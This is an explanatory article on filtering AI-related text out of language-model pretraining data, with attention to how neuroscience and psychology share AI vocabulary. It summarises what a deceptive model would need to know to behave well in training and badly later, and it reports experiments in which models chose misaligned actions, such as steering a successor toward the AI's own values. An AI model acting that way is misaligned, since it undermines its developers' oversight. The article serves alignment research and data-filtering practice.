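# Separating text about AI from neuroscience and cognitive science when filtering training corpora

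## What does it mean to filter AI text out of a corpus, and why is brain science the hard case?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It first learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a large body of text taken mostly from the web, before its developers train it to act as an assistant. Even a small research model may train on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too much text for anyone to read through. The corpus includes news reports, recipes, court rulings, scientific papers and a great deal of writing about artificial intelligence.

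Filtering a corpus means leaving part of it out before training starts. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) divides the methods into two families. In one, people write rules, such as deleting any page that contains words from a list. In the other, they train a small model on examples of wanted and unwanted text and use its scores to sort the rest. A filter can remove whole documents or single sentences. Developers have long used filters to remove advertising, obscenity and garbled pages.

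Filters aimed at a subject work the same way. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted a model that knew less about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness, removed those that scored above a cut-off, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. They started from scratch because existing methods for removing knowledge from a finished model often leave it recoverable or damage other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical knowledge token by token and found that this did less harm to other abilities than removing whole documents.

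Nothing in the procedure depends on the subject, and some researchers have pointed it at text about AI.

### Why remove text about AI

One reason to filter is that text about AI may affect how a model behaves. During pretraining, a model learns how many kinds of characters talk and act, and its developers later instruct it to respond as one particular character, an AI assistant. Science fiction and AI safety research contain many AI characters who deceive their makers or resist being switched off. A model trained on these stories may come to act them out, a worry TurnTrout (2025) named in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. ("Misalignment" is behaviour that goes against what the people responsible for a system intend.) *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support, finding that a model trained on filtered text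 chose the misaligned option in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered text.

A model also acquires part of its picture of itself after pretraining. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, followed two families of open models through their training and looked for assistants' stock denial of being conscious. It was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later. Only at that later stage did the models also begin to speak in the first person as an AI by default. Filtering the corpus therefore probably affects what a model associates with AIs more than whether it calls itself one.

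The other reason concerns what a model knows about itself. The blog post *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) lists what a model with bad aims would have to know to behave well during training and badly later. It would need to know that it is an AI in training, and how training by gradient descent works. (Gradient descent adjusts a model in many small steps, each chosen to lower its error a little.) It would also need some idea of its own architecture, how deployment differs from training, and what its overseers are looking for. Much of this is on the web, so the post proposes leaving out documents about a model's "own internal workings" and about methods for catching misbehaviour.

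A crude version of the proposal would drop the main forums for discussing AI alignment and the machine-learning papers on the largest preprint server. The post's guess is that this would remove about 80% of the targeted material and miss a fair number of documents. Filtering by source would also miss any text about AI in a psychology textbook, which comes from neither place.

Some designs for safe AI go further and call for a system with no self-knowledge of this kind. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, another blog post, describes a system whose model of the world contains no "me". Such a system might learn from the news that an AI project runs on a certain supercomputer in Mexico and never conclude that it is that project. It could even read its own source code without recognizing itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which estimates the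 probability of answers to questions and has "no built-in situational awareness". In the newest version of that proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues (2026) keep the text but mark each training statement as an observation or as somebody's claim. These designs give a reason to want an AI that is ignorant of itself more than a reason to filter its training data, because their proponents rely on the training procedure to produce that ignorance.

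*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a related idea called "STEM AI", a system trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics so that it has little occasion to model humans. Kumar and Garrabrant, who favour more work on systems without models of humans, point out that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who designed it. Similarly, a corpus stripped of AI text would presumably still carry some information about AI, since people who know about AI wrote much of what remains.

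It is unclear how far filtering could keep a model ignorant of itself, because knowing how language models work is different from knowing that one is a language model. *Scheming AIs* (2023) grants that pretraining data contains plenty about how such models are trained, but finds it less clear how much this tells a model about its own situation, or whether predicting text gives a model much of a self-concept. *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* reports early tests of whether models could tell, for example, if an input came from pretraining or from deployment. Only the most capable models of the time beat chance, and scores rose when the prompt told the model what it was. This suggests that technical knowledge alone may not amount to self-knowledge, but also that one sentence in a prompt can provide what is missing. The self-knowledge reason for filtering still rests mostly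 on argument, while the behavioural reason is supported by a controlled experiment.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Any filter removes some text it should have kept and keeps some it should have removed. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents, 10 of them unwanted. A classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher chooses a threshold, the score above which a document goes. With invented counts, two choices of threshold might turn out like this:

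| Threshold | Unwanted, removed | Unwanted, kept | Wanted, removed | Wanted, kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 89 | 5/6 = 83% | 5/10 = 50% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 78 | 8/20 = 40% | 8/10 = 80% |

Precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removed. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes three more unwanted documents but also removes eleven more good ones. Leakage is the unwanted text that remains in the corpus, five documents in the upper row and two in the lower.

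Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the corpus that belongs to the unwanted class, which is 10% here. If a corpus of 1,000 documents also has just 10 unwanted ones, and the classifier errs at the same rates, the lower threshold still catches 8 of them but removes 132 good documents, so precision falls from 40% to about 6%. The number of unwanted documents that leak through also grows with the size of the corpus. In a billion documents with a prevalence of 1%, a recall of 80% leaves two million unwanted documents in place.

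When Chen and colleagues set their filter's threshold to 0.939, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the one they were removing.

Even a filter that missed nothing would not guarantee that a model stays ignorant of the filtered subject. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on records of chess games without checks, then tested them on games with checks. Among the legal replies to check, these models ranked the move actually played first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained without the restriction. They were much worse at telling legal replies from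 illegal ones, so the filter had some effect, but they had learned much of the skill from the rest of the data. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that less data is needed to regain it as models improve. It is unknown whether the same is true of a model's knowledge of its own workings.

### Talk about AI, and descriptions of the machinery

All these counts depend on which documents are considered unwanted, and that differs between the two reasons for filtering. The behavioural reason applies to AI discourse, which is text about AI systems, including what they are, how they behave, and what people hope or fear from them. A news story about a chatbot that insulted a customer is AI discourse. The self-knowledge reason also applies to self-relevant technical content, which is text that describes the kind of machinery or training the model itself has, whether or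 not it mentions AI. A derivation of gradient descent in a psychology textbook is self-relevant technical content. A paper on how a chatbot's internal layers work belongs to both categories.

A filter can do very well on one kind of text and fail completely on the other. In the earlier example of 100 documents, suppose the ten unwanted ones are news stories and science fiction about AI, and four of the other ninety are lecture notes on how artificial networks learn that never mention AI. A blocklist (a list of words whose presence marks a document for removal) containing the names of chatbots, AI companies and film robots could catch all ten stories and none of the lecture notes. Its recall would be 100% for someone worried about behaviour, but zero for someone who wants the lecture notes out. A blocklist built from "gradient descent" and "hidden layer" would do the opposite.

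The stakes also differ. According to the 2023 blog post, a deceptive model must know several things. Lecture notes from a neuroscience course could teach it two of them, how gradient descent works and something about the architecture. The notes would contain little about what overseers look for and nothing to show the model that it is in training.

### Why brain science shares the words

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of many copies of a short one. The short one, a unit or artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function:

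y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A common choice of f keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs of 1 and 0.25, weights of 2 and −1, and b at zero, the output is 1.75. If the two weights are swapped, the sum becomes −0.5, so the output is 0. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. A language model has billions of weights. Training compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Most current language models also have attention layers, which compute how much each earlier token should count towards the prediction.

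Nearly every noun in that description was used earlier in the study of brains and minds, so no keyword separates sentences about brains from sentences about machines. A neuron is a cell, and neurons joined by synapses form networks. Psychologists studied learning in rats and children before anyone trained a computer, and they use "attention" to mean selecting some of what the senses deliver. A reward can be juice given to a thirsty monkey as well as a number that a program tries to increase. The borrowing now goes both ways. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* lists an algorithm resembling the neocortex and a descendant of the language model GPT-2 as two examples of one kind of system, and describes the human brain in a footnote as running on self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning, both terms from machine learning.

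The mathematics overlaps too. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of animal conditioning from 1972, when a bell precedes food, the association between them grows in proportion to the gap between the food that came and the food the animal expected. A single artificial unit with input x, output y = wx, target t and error ½(t − y)² learns in the same way. Gradient descent changes its weight w by η(t − y)x, where η is a small constant. The weight corresponds to the strength of the association, and t − y to the gap between actual and expected food. A chapter on Pavlov's dogs can therefore contain the core of a lesson in training neural networks without mentioning computers.

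Other subjects have a milder form of the problem. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered out knowledge useful for biological weapons, passed documents containing words like "pathogen" to a classifier for a second look, because such words are as common in school biology lessons as in weapons manuals. "Pathogen" at least means the same thing in both, whereas a neuron in the cortex and a neuron in a language model are different things, despite their shared name, history and some of their equations. No published study seems to have measured how filters for AI text treat neuroscience and cognitive science, so the nearest figures come from filters for weapons and medicine.

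The difficulty is greatest in boundary documents, which careful people could label either way. Whether they should go depends on the rule a researcher adopts, from a narrow one that removes only AI discourse to a broad one that takes in every description of an artificial neural network. Four kinds come up again and again, each shown here with an invented sentence:

- Explanations of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error, turn up in cognitive science courses as accounts of how a mind might learn. "The network compares its answer with the correct past tense, and every connection changes according to its share of the mistake."
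- Histories of psychology usually have a page or two on the perceptron, an early learning machine from the 1950s. "Rosenblatt, a psychologist, meant the perceptron to show how a brain could learn to recognise shapes."
- Computational neuroscientists build artificial networks as models of brain tissue and check them against recordings from animals. "We trained a network to name objects in photographs and compared its middle layers with the responses of cells in the monkey's visual cortex."
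- Biology papers often use machine learning as a laboratory tool and describe it in a paragraph of the methods section, between the staining protocol and the statistics. "We traced the cell outlines with a convolutional network trained on 200 hand-labelled images."

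## Which texts count as being about AI?

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels on its training examples, so whoever labels them decides what counts as AI. In *DeepDiveAI*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024) set out to identify the AI papers in a very large research database. They used 22,000 papers from three machine-learning conferences as examples of AI, and 22,000 papers from fields such as agriculture, nursing and dentistry as examples of everything else. Their first classifier correctly sorted about 98.6% of held-out papers, but only 70% of 1,963 papers from computer science journals that experts had labelled by hand. It had learned to separate machine learning from distant fields, which is much easier than separating AI from the rest of computer science. One of the three conferences, NeurIPS, also covers computational neuroscience, so any of its papers on brain models were labelled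 as AI.

Most published work on labelling text about AI comes from researchers who count papers, and hardly any comes from people who filter corpora. These researchers have taken their labels from keywords, subject categories chosen by authors, library headings and, more recently, language models. Nearly all of them work with titles and abstracts, which are tidier than web pages, so a corpus filter would probably have a higher error rate than they report.

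### Keywords

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, began with a list of 100 words and phrases. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2021) describe how they repeatedly ran a search, read the results and revised the list until they were satisfied. A paper counted as AI if any term appeared in its title or abstract. Measured against papers whose authors had filed them under AI subjects, the list had a precision of 76% and a recall of 43%. It did best on papers from 2019, the year CSET wrote it, and steadily worse on older ones back to 2010. A training corpus includes much older text, and a list of recent terms will probably miss many of the names people used for these machines in 1960 or 1985.

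Some of the terms are common in psychology. CSET's list includes "associative learning" and "spatial learning", which psychologists would use to describe a dog learning to salivate at a bell or a rat remembering a maze. Sjögårde (2022) searched for "sequence learning" and "brain-machine interface" to find AI research at a Swedish medical university. A widely used query by Liu, Shapira and Yue, reprinted in *An ensemble approach for research article classification* (Lu et al., 2024), matches any word beginning with "connectionis" and any mention of a "neural model".

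The publisher Elsevier collected 800,000 candidate terms from syllabuses, textbooks, patents and news coverage, and cut them down to 797. Dunham and colleagues report that the outside experts Elsevier consulted could not agree on any set of keywords that covered the field and was still specific to AI. Elsevier then had its own experts score each term on a three-point scale, and asked the outside experts to label papers instead. When Dunham's team rebuilt the method and trained it on their own data, it had a precision of 74% and a recall of 49%, finding only slightly more of the relevant papers than a list one-eighth as long.

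Lu et al. used a stricter test, keeping a term only if all of 20 randomly chosen papers containing it were about AI. Their final list has "artificial neural network" and "convolutional neural network", but neither "perceptron" nor "neural network" on its own. The test was still lenient, because they drew the 20 papers from the results of an earlier search for AI. "Reinforcement learning" passed, although it is also a standard phrase in research on how animals learn from reward.

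### Categories that authors choose

arXiv is a repository where researchers post papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Authors choose one or more subject tags and editors review them. Dunham and colleagues counted six tags as AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning (cs.LG), language, vision, robotics and multi-agent systems. A classifier they trained on these tags reached a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%, about twice the recall of the keywords. It is also easy to bring up to date, since authors keep tagging new papers.

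The tags depend partly on who an author hopes will read the paper. Under arXiv's guidance, machine learning is a suitable main category for papers that apply its methods, unless the application has its own category and that category's readers are the main audience. Suppose a laboratory trains an artificial network to predict recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. If the authors file the paper only under Neurons and Cognition (q-bio.NC), it becomes an example of text that is not about AI, but adding cs.LG to attract machine-learning readers would make it an example of text about AI.

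The same thing happens within computer science, in the category Neural and Evolutionary Computing (cs.NE). Dunham and colleagues left it out to match arXiv's own description of AI, but suggested that others might add it. Of the 2,942 papers with cs.NE as their main category, 39% also carried one of the six AI tags. The remaining 1,800 or so counted as not AI, though many of them were presumably about artificial neural networks.

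The same study comes closest to a published measurement of the overlap between AI and brain science. Dunham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each tag and ran them over journal papers from other fields. The artificial intelligence classifier flagged 11% of papers in neuroscience and neurology, and the computer vision classifier flagged 15%. In cell biology, they flagged 1% and 2%. Nobody labelled these papers by hand, so the 15% could be papers that use AI to read brain scans, studies of human eyesight that share words with computer vision, or both. The team did not include psychology because they ran the classifiers only on fields likely to overlap with arXiv's.

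### Library headings

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) attaches headings from a fixed vocabulary to the papers in PubMed, its index of biomedical research. The record for one heading, NLM's *Neural Networks, Computer* (2026), has "Connectionist Models" and "Perceptrons" among its synonyms and includes a warning not to confuse the heading with anatomical networks, which belong under NLM's *Nerve Net* (2026). These headings separate papers about biological networks from papers about software more cleanly than any keyword search does.

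The headings do much less to separate software that does a practical task from software that serves as a theory of the brain. NLM's *Models, Neurological* (2024) covers anything that simulates the nervous system, with or without computers, so an artificial network that imitates the cortex fits both this heading and the one for computer neural networks. University of Colorado's *Computing Methodologies*, a list of papers under the computer heading, includes a method of screening children for heart murmurs a few lines from a model of perseveration (repeating a response that no longer fits). DeCS's *Neural Networks, Computer*, the neural network heading in a Latin American version of the vocabulary, has the shelf mark WL 26.5, and WL is NLM's class for the nervous system.

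More detailed headings may not help. NLM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for 2025 MeSH* lists terms such as "Multilayer Perceptrons" and "Recurrent Neural Networks", which classify networks by design, and a model of the hippocampus could have either design. Specialists also disagree about which headings belong to AI. Sjögårde dropped "Expert Systems" from his search because he considered it not specific to AI, whereas arXiv lists expert systems first in the description of its artificial intelligence category.

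### Labels from a language model

Researchers can now describe the texts they want and have a language model label them. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether papers belonged to the field of AI or machine-learning research. They tried nine prompts, which gave the model the role of a reader, a researcher or an expert and varied the instructions. The role made almost no difference. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from under 80% to over 90% when the prompt included a warning that some papers might be scientific but not exactly AI, and an instruction to use the label "AI" only when confident.

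GPT-4 agreed with the arXiv tags up to 94% of the time, but always answering "not AI" would match them 84% of the time on a sample with the same mix as the study's full dataset, where about 16% of the arXiv papers were AI. None of the nine prompts defined AI. A classifier that Toney-Wails and colleagues trained on GPT's labels identified 82% of papers from 13 leading AI conferences as AI, compared with 73% for one trained on arXiv tags. The first classifier may just have applied the AI label more loosely, since 30% of the papers it called AI in testing were labelled as not AI by GPT.

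A narrower question seems to produce better labels. For the CSET brief *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each paper in a sentence, including its motivation and methods, and then decide from the summary whether the paper was relevant to developing large language models. On a hand-labelled sample, precision was 88% and recall was 100%, but the same procedure found only 73% of papers on chip design. Including the motivation in the summary might help to distinguish brain models from engineering tools, which would be worth testing.

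A filter also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Zhou and colleagues let their labelling model answer "ambiguous", then counted every ambiguous paper as not AI. A corpus filter that did the same would keep every document labelled ambiguous.

Lu et al. give some reason to worry less about definitions. They had two computer science students label 4,000 papers, using a definition of AI as technology that employs statistical learning and perceives its environment in order to choose actions that serve its goals. An AI expert settled the disagreements. When Lu et al. relabelled a small set under different definitions, agreement was around 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their classifier, which combined keywords, journal categories and a language model trained on scientific text, had a precision of about 92% and a recall of 97%. The query by Liu, Shapira and Yue had a precision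 of 98% on the same papers but found only 67% of the AI ones.

These are good numbers, but the 4,000 papers came from search results for AI, so the 97% leaves out any papers the search missed. Most papers are also easy to classify, so two definitions can agree on nine papers in ten and still disagree about every model of the visual cortex. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared two automatic labelling methods. The methods agreed almost perfectly on which papers were not AI, and the disagreements were among the papers that one of them had labelled as AI.

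### How far the methods agree

The best evidence on how much the choice of labels matters comes from *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), which compares four methods on the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. The first uses an expanded keyword list. The second compares each paper with Wikipedia's descriptions of research fields and counts it as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning is among its three closest subfields. The third is a classifier trained on arXiv tags, and the fourth is a map that groups papers by who cites whom and labels each group by majority. *Identifying AI Research* measures precision and recall on arXiv papers, using the six AI tags as the right answers.

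| Method | Papers it called AI | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.5 million | 79% | 62% |
| Similarity to field descriptions | 2.7 million | 80% | 64% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv tags | 2.7 million | 89% | 87% |
| Citation groups | 1.7 million | 89% | 72% |

Three of the totals are nearly equal, but they count different sets of papers. Together, the four methods labeled 5 million papers as AI, and all four agreed on about 595,000 (12%) of them. More than a quarter of the keyword results appeared in no other method's results. The true disagreement may be larger, because the citation map used an earlier version of the arXiv classifier to label its English-language groups, so those two methods were bound to overlap. The arXiv classifier also had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on the same kind of labels used to evaluate it.

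A filter built on any of these methods would remove a different few million papers, but that doesn't make one method right and the others wrong. If a paper reports only that "AI text" was removed, readers can't tell which set of papers that means.

### Three rules

Newer studies have begun to use finer categories than AI and non-AI. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) used a language model to read full papers and separate research on AI from research that uses AI in another science. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) distinguishes four modes. Foundational papers develop AI methods, Adaptation papers modify them for a particular science, Tool papers apply them unchanged, and Discussion papers are about AI but don't use it.

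Anyone filtering a corpus needs similar distinctions, though the cuts fall in other places. Three rules cover most of what a researcher might want:

- The **narrow rule** removes AI discourse and nothing else, so a passage goes only if AI systems are its subject.
- The **middle rule** removes AI discourse, together with any passage that explains machine learning as engineering or uses it to get a job done, such as sorting images or predicting a diagnosis.
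- The **broad rule** removes all of that, together with any description of an artificial neural network or its learning rule, even where the network is a model of the brain.

Of the four modes Ding and colleagues describe, the narrow rule mainly targets Discussion, and the middle rule adds the other three. None of the modes covers brain models, which only the broad rule removes.

The table applies the rules to six short invented passages. The last column shows whether the passage contains any of the 104 English terms on CSET's 2023 keyword list.

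| Passage | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Keyword match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology reader: "An interrogator trades typed messages with a person and a machine, and must decide which is which." | Remove | Remove | Remove | No |
| Philosophy notes: "A man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions from a rulebook. A computer, Searle argues, understands no more than he does." | Remove | Remove | Remove | No |
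| Brain-scan study: "We used a support vector machine to work out from each scan whether the volunteer saw a face." | Keep | Remove | Remove | Yes |
| Neuropsychology paper: "We cut a third of the links in our connectionist model of reading, and it made our patients' mistakes." | Keep | Keep | Remove | No |
| Physiology paper: "With inhibition blocked, the neural network in the cultured slice fired in bursts." | Keep | Keep | Keep | Yes |
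| Conditioning study: "In associative learning, dopamine cells respond to the gap between the juice that came and the juice the monkey expected." | Keep | Keep | Keep | Yes |

Of the three passages that the keywords match, only the brain-scan study would be removed under any of the rules. Because the six passages were chosen for their difficulty, they can't be used to estimate how often keywords and rules disagree, but they show that a keyword list does not even roughly approximate any of the rules.

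The psychology reader is describing the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, so a search for it finds modern commentary on the game but misses Turing's essay. The game is still AI discourse, and it matters for behaviour because the machine wins by passing itself off as a person. The essay also ends by proposing to build a simple "child machine" and teach it with rewards and punishments. A passage-level filter could remove that part under the middle rule even if its labeller had classed the game itself as philosophy.

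John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is harder to classify. He meant it as an argument that running the right program is not enough to have a mind, and a text that presents it that way is AI discourse. But a linguistics lecturer might use it to argue that following grammatical rules is different from knowing a language, without mentioning computers. The narrow rule keeps that version. A labeller therefore has to judge what the passage is about and can't rely on Searle's name.

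### The case for and against each rule

The narrow rule suits someone worried about a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues had that worry and used a blocklist to filter out talk about AI. The rule removes very little science, although a model trained without Turing or Searle would presumably be less useful for the philosophy of mind. It is useless for preventing a model from learning how it works. It also has the fewest existing labels. arXiv and PubMed label research, not news stories or films, and Ding and colleagues dropped their Discussion papers from the analysis because they were interested in scientists who use AI. Somebody would have to label most of the relevant text from scratch.

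The middle rule is the one with labeled data, since machine-learning papers on arXiv are close to what it removes. A researcher could train a classifier for it now and know roughly how well it worked. The rule also removes the tutorials and textbooks that explain training most fully. Its weakness is that it sorts by purpose. It removes the passage about the support vector machine in the brain-scan study, even though that method draws a boundary between two groups of data points and has little in common with a language model. Yet it keeps the connectionist model of reading, which has units, weighted links and a learning rule, as a language model does.

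Removing every passage about AI from methods sections would remove a good deal of biology and medicine but hide almost nothing about how a language model works. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) counts 310,957 of 41.3 million natural-science papers, or 0.75%, as using AI. The most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. The purpose of a text can also be hard to determine, since a laboratory may train a network to recognise photographs and then study the same network as a model of the visual cortex.

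Only the broad rule follows from the aim of keeping a model ignorant of its own machinery, because it classifies a passage by what it describes, regardless of its purpose. It should also make labelling easier, since a labeller need only check whether the passage describes an artificial neural network. But it would remove decades of work on reading, memory and perception that used such networks as theories of the mind. As with Chen and colleagues' weapons filter, the neighbouring sciences, in this case psychology and neuroscience, would probably lose the most. The rule would still keep the dopamine passage, with its account of learning from error. Extending the rule to every such account would remove so much of the psychology of conditioning that it would be simpler to exclude psychology textbooks altogether.

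For someone with only one of the two worries, then, it is hard to recommend the middle rule for any reason except convenience. A researcher who is unsure can put off the choice by asking the labeller three questions about each passage instead of one: whether its subject is AI systems, whether it explains machine learning or applies it to a task, and whether it describes an artificial neural network. The answers are enough to apply any of the three rules. Dunham and colleagues similarly built their definition of AI from separate subject tags so that others could add or drop a subject and see how much the results changed.

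## How do keyword lists and classifiers draw the line?

Having a large language model judge every passage in a corpus would cost too much. The corpus used in *Deep Ignorance* and by Tice and colleagues has about 410 million documents. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best labeller Chen and colleagues tested, but they found it too expensive to run over their whole corpus. Researchers therefore use cheaper filters: a blocklist, a small document classifier, or a blocklist followed by a classifier that checks the documents it flags. Nobody seems to have built any of the published filters with brain science in mind, so how they treat it is mostly a side effect of other choices.

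### Blocklists

The simplest blocklist discards a document at the first match. Others require several matches or a particular combination of terms, and the matching rule can matter as much as the choice of words.

Tice and colleagues wrote their list by hand, adding terms that tend to turn up in writing about misbehaving AIs, such as "superintelligence" and "The Terminator". It has 685 terms in nine categories:

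| Category | Terms | Examples | What discards a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction AIs | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | One term alone |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | One term alone |
| AI laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, DeepMind | One term alone |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | One term alone |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | An entity plus a term from any category below |
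| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates | A term plus an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | A term plus an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | A term plus an entity |
| Extinction-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | A term plus an entity |

(RLHF is a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A transformer is the design, built around attention layers, that most current language models share.)

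The list has 221 instant terms, and the program discards any document that contains one of them. The other 464 terms work by co-occurrence, so "robot" counts only if "kills" or "goals" appears in the same document. The program ignores case and searches the full text, so the two terms can be far apart.

Long documents, such as scientific papers and book chapters, are therefore much more likely to be removed, whatever their subject. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 50 names an intelligent entity and one page in 5 contains a negative term, independently of each other. A single page has a 0.4% chance of containing both, but a 20-page document has a 33% chance. Token-level filtering would at least keep the unflagged text.

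To tune the list, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, most of them from web pages containing science-fiction terms, the forum LessWrong and a collection of AI safety literature. They counted 230 as targets, which were either writing about misaligned AIs or stories of any intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. They wanted a list that caught all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data.

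The finished list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a shorter final stage of pretraining on longer and better text. Most of the flagged documents triggered the co-occurrence rule, and general AI terms were the next most common reason. Among individual triggers, however, technical phrases such as "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" were the most common, so a filter meant for AI discourse removed a lot of text that the narrow rule would keep.

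The combination of "agents" and "risk" was another top trigger. Writers on AI call a system that acts on its own an agent, but doctors use the same word for anything that causes a disease, and they often write about risk. Tice and colleagues report that the filter mainly caught writing on science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government matters, and the word "agents" presumably accounts for some of the biology.

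One of the removed documents that the team prints is a podcast transcript. The host spends most of it advertising a free course on networking. His guest then says that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any other species as intelligent as they are. The passage does not mention AI, but it fits the team's broad definition of a target.

The table shows how the rules apply to neuroscience, using four invented sentences and the terms that Tice and colleagues give as examples. It treats each sentence as the only part of its document that could match.

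| Sentence | Match | Blocklist | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A faulty transformer in the stimulator put a 50-hertz hum on every recording." | "transformer", instant | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| "A surgical robot placed the electrodes, and the patient regained consciousness within the hour." | "robot" with "consciousness" | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| "Consciousness faded as slow waves spread across the cortex." | "consciousness" alone | Keep | Keep | Keep |
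| "Each connection changed by its share of the error, until the units responded to edges as cells in the visual cortex do." | None | Keep | Keep | Remove |

The blocklist would discard one paper for mentioning its power supply and another for mentioning its surgical equipment. It would keep the sentence about connections and errors, which describes an artificial network learning and is the only one of the four that the broad rule excludes. Adding "connection" or "error" to the list would catch that sentence, but it would also discard a lot of unrelated text.

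The list's recall on brain science is unknown. Tice and colleagues used the 230 targets to design the list, so its success on them is weak evidence of how it would perform on other kinds of documents. Even if the 230 had been a fresh random sample and the list had caught every one, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. That limit would apply only to the population sampled, which was mostly science fiction and AI safety writing. A connectionist paper on reading was never a target, so missing it would not have counted as an error.

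Pattern matching can also miss plain statements about AI. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's willingness to trust and cooperate, filtered its training documents by pattern matching. Some descriptions of AI assistants still got through, as did documents that connected AI-generated output with aggression at work.

### What the filter did to the models

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They replaced the text the filter had removed by repeating randomly chosen documents from the rest, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. Two more models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents written by other language models. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs choosing misaligned actions, and the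 other's showed AIs behaving well in similar situations.

The test consisted of 4,174 situations with two possible actions each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it follow the developers' specification or the AI's own values. The misaligned action was always one that would help an AI with almost any goal. The team drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action before it had any training as an assistant:

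| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding text about well-behaved AIs helped much more. The synthetic documents were based on the article questions, which might explain the 9%, but the rate fell by almost as much on the textbook questions, which were not used to create any of the documents. When Tice and colleagues combined the filter with the added text, the filter helped little, and most of that benefit disappeared after assistant training. They judged the gain too small to justify the work of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful data.

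Guessing would produce a misaligned choice half the time, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for the aligned action. The filter strengthened that preference. It removed technical writing and biology along with the stories about dangerous AIs, so it is hard to tell which part of the removed text was responsible. None of the four main models was trained on data with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Training costs also kept the team from repeating the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

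Filtering hardly changed general ability. After assistant training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven standard tests, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered one. Even so, Tice and colleagues call their rule-based filter "likely unsuitable for production training runs", because they accepted many false positives to miss as little as possible. The crude filter was good enough for their purpose, which was to find out whether AI discourse affects behaviour.

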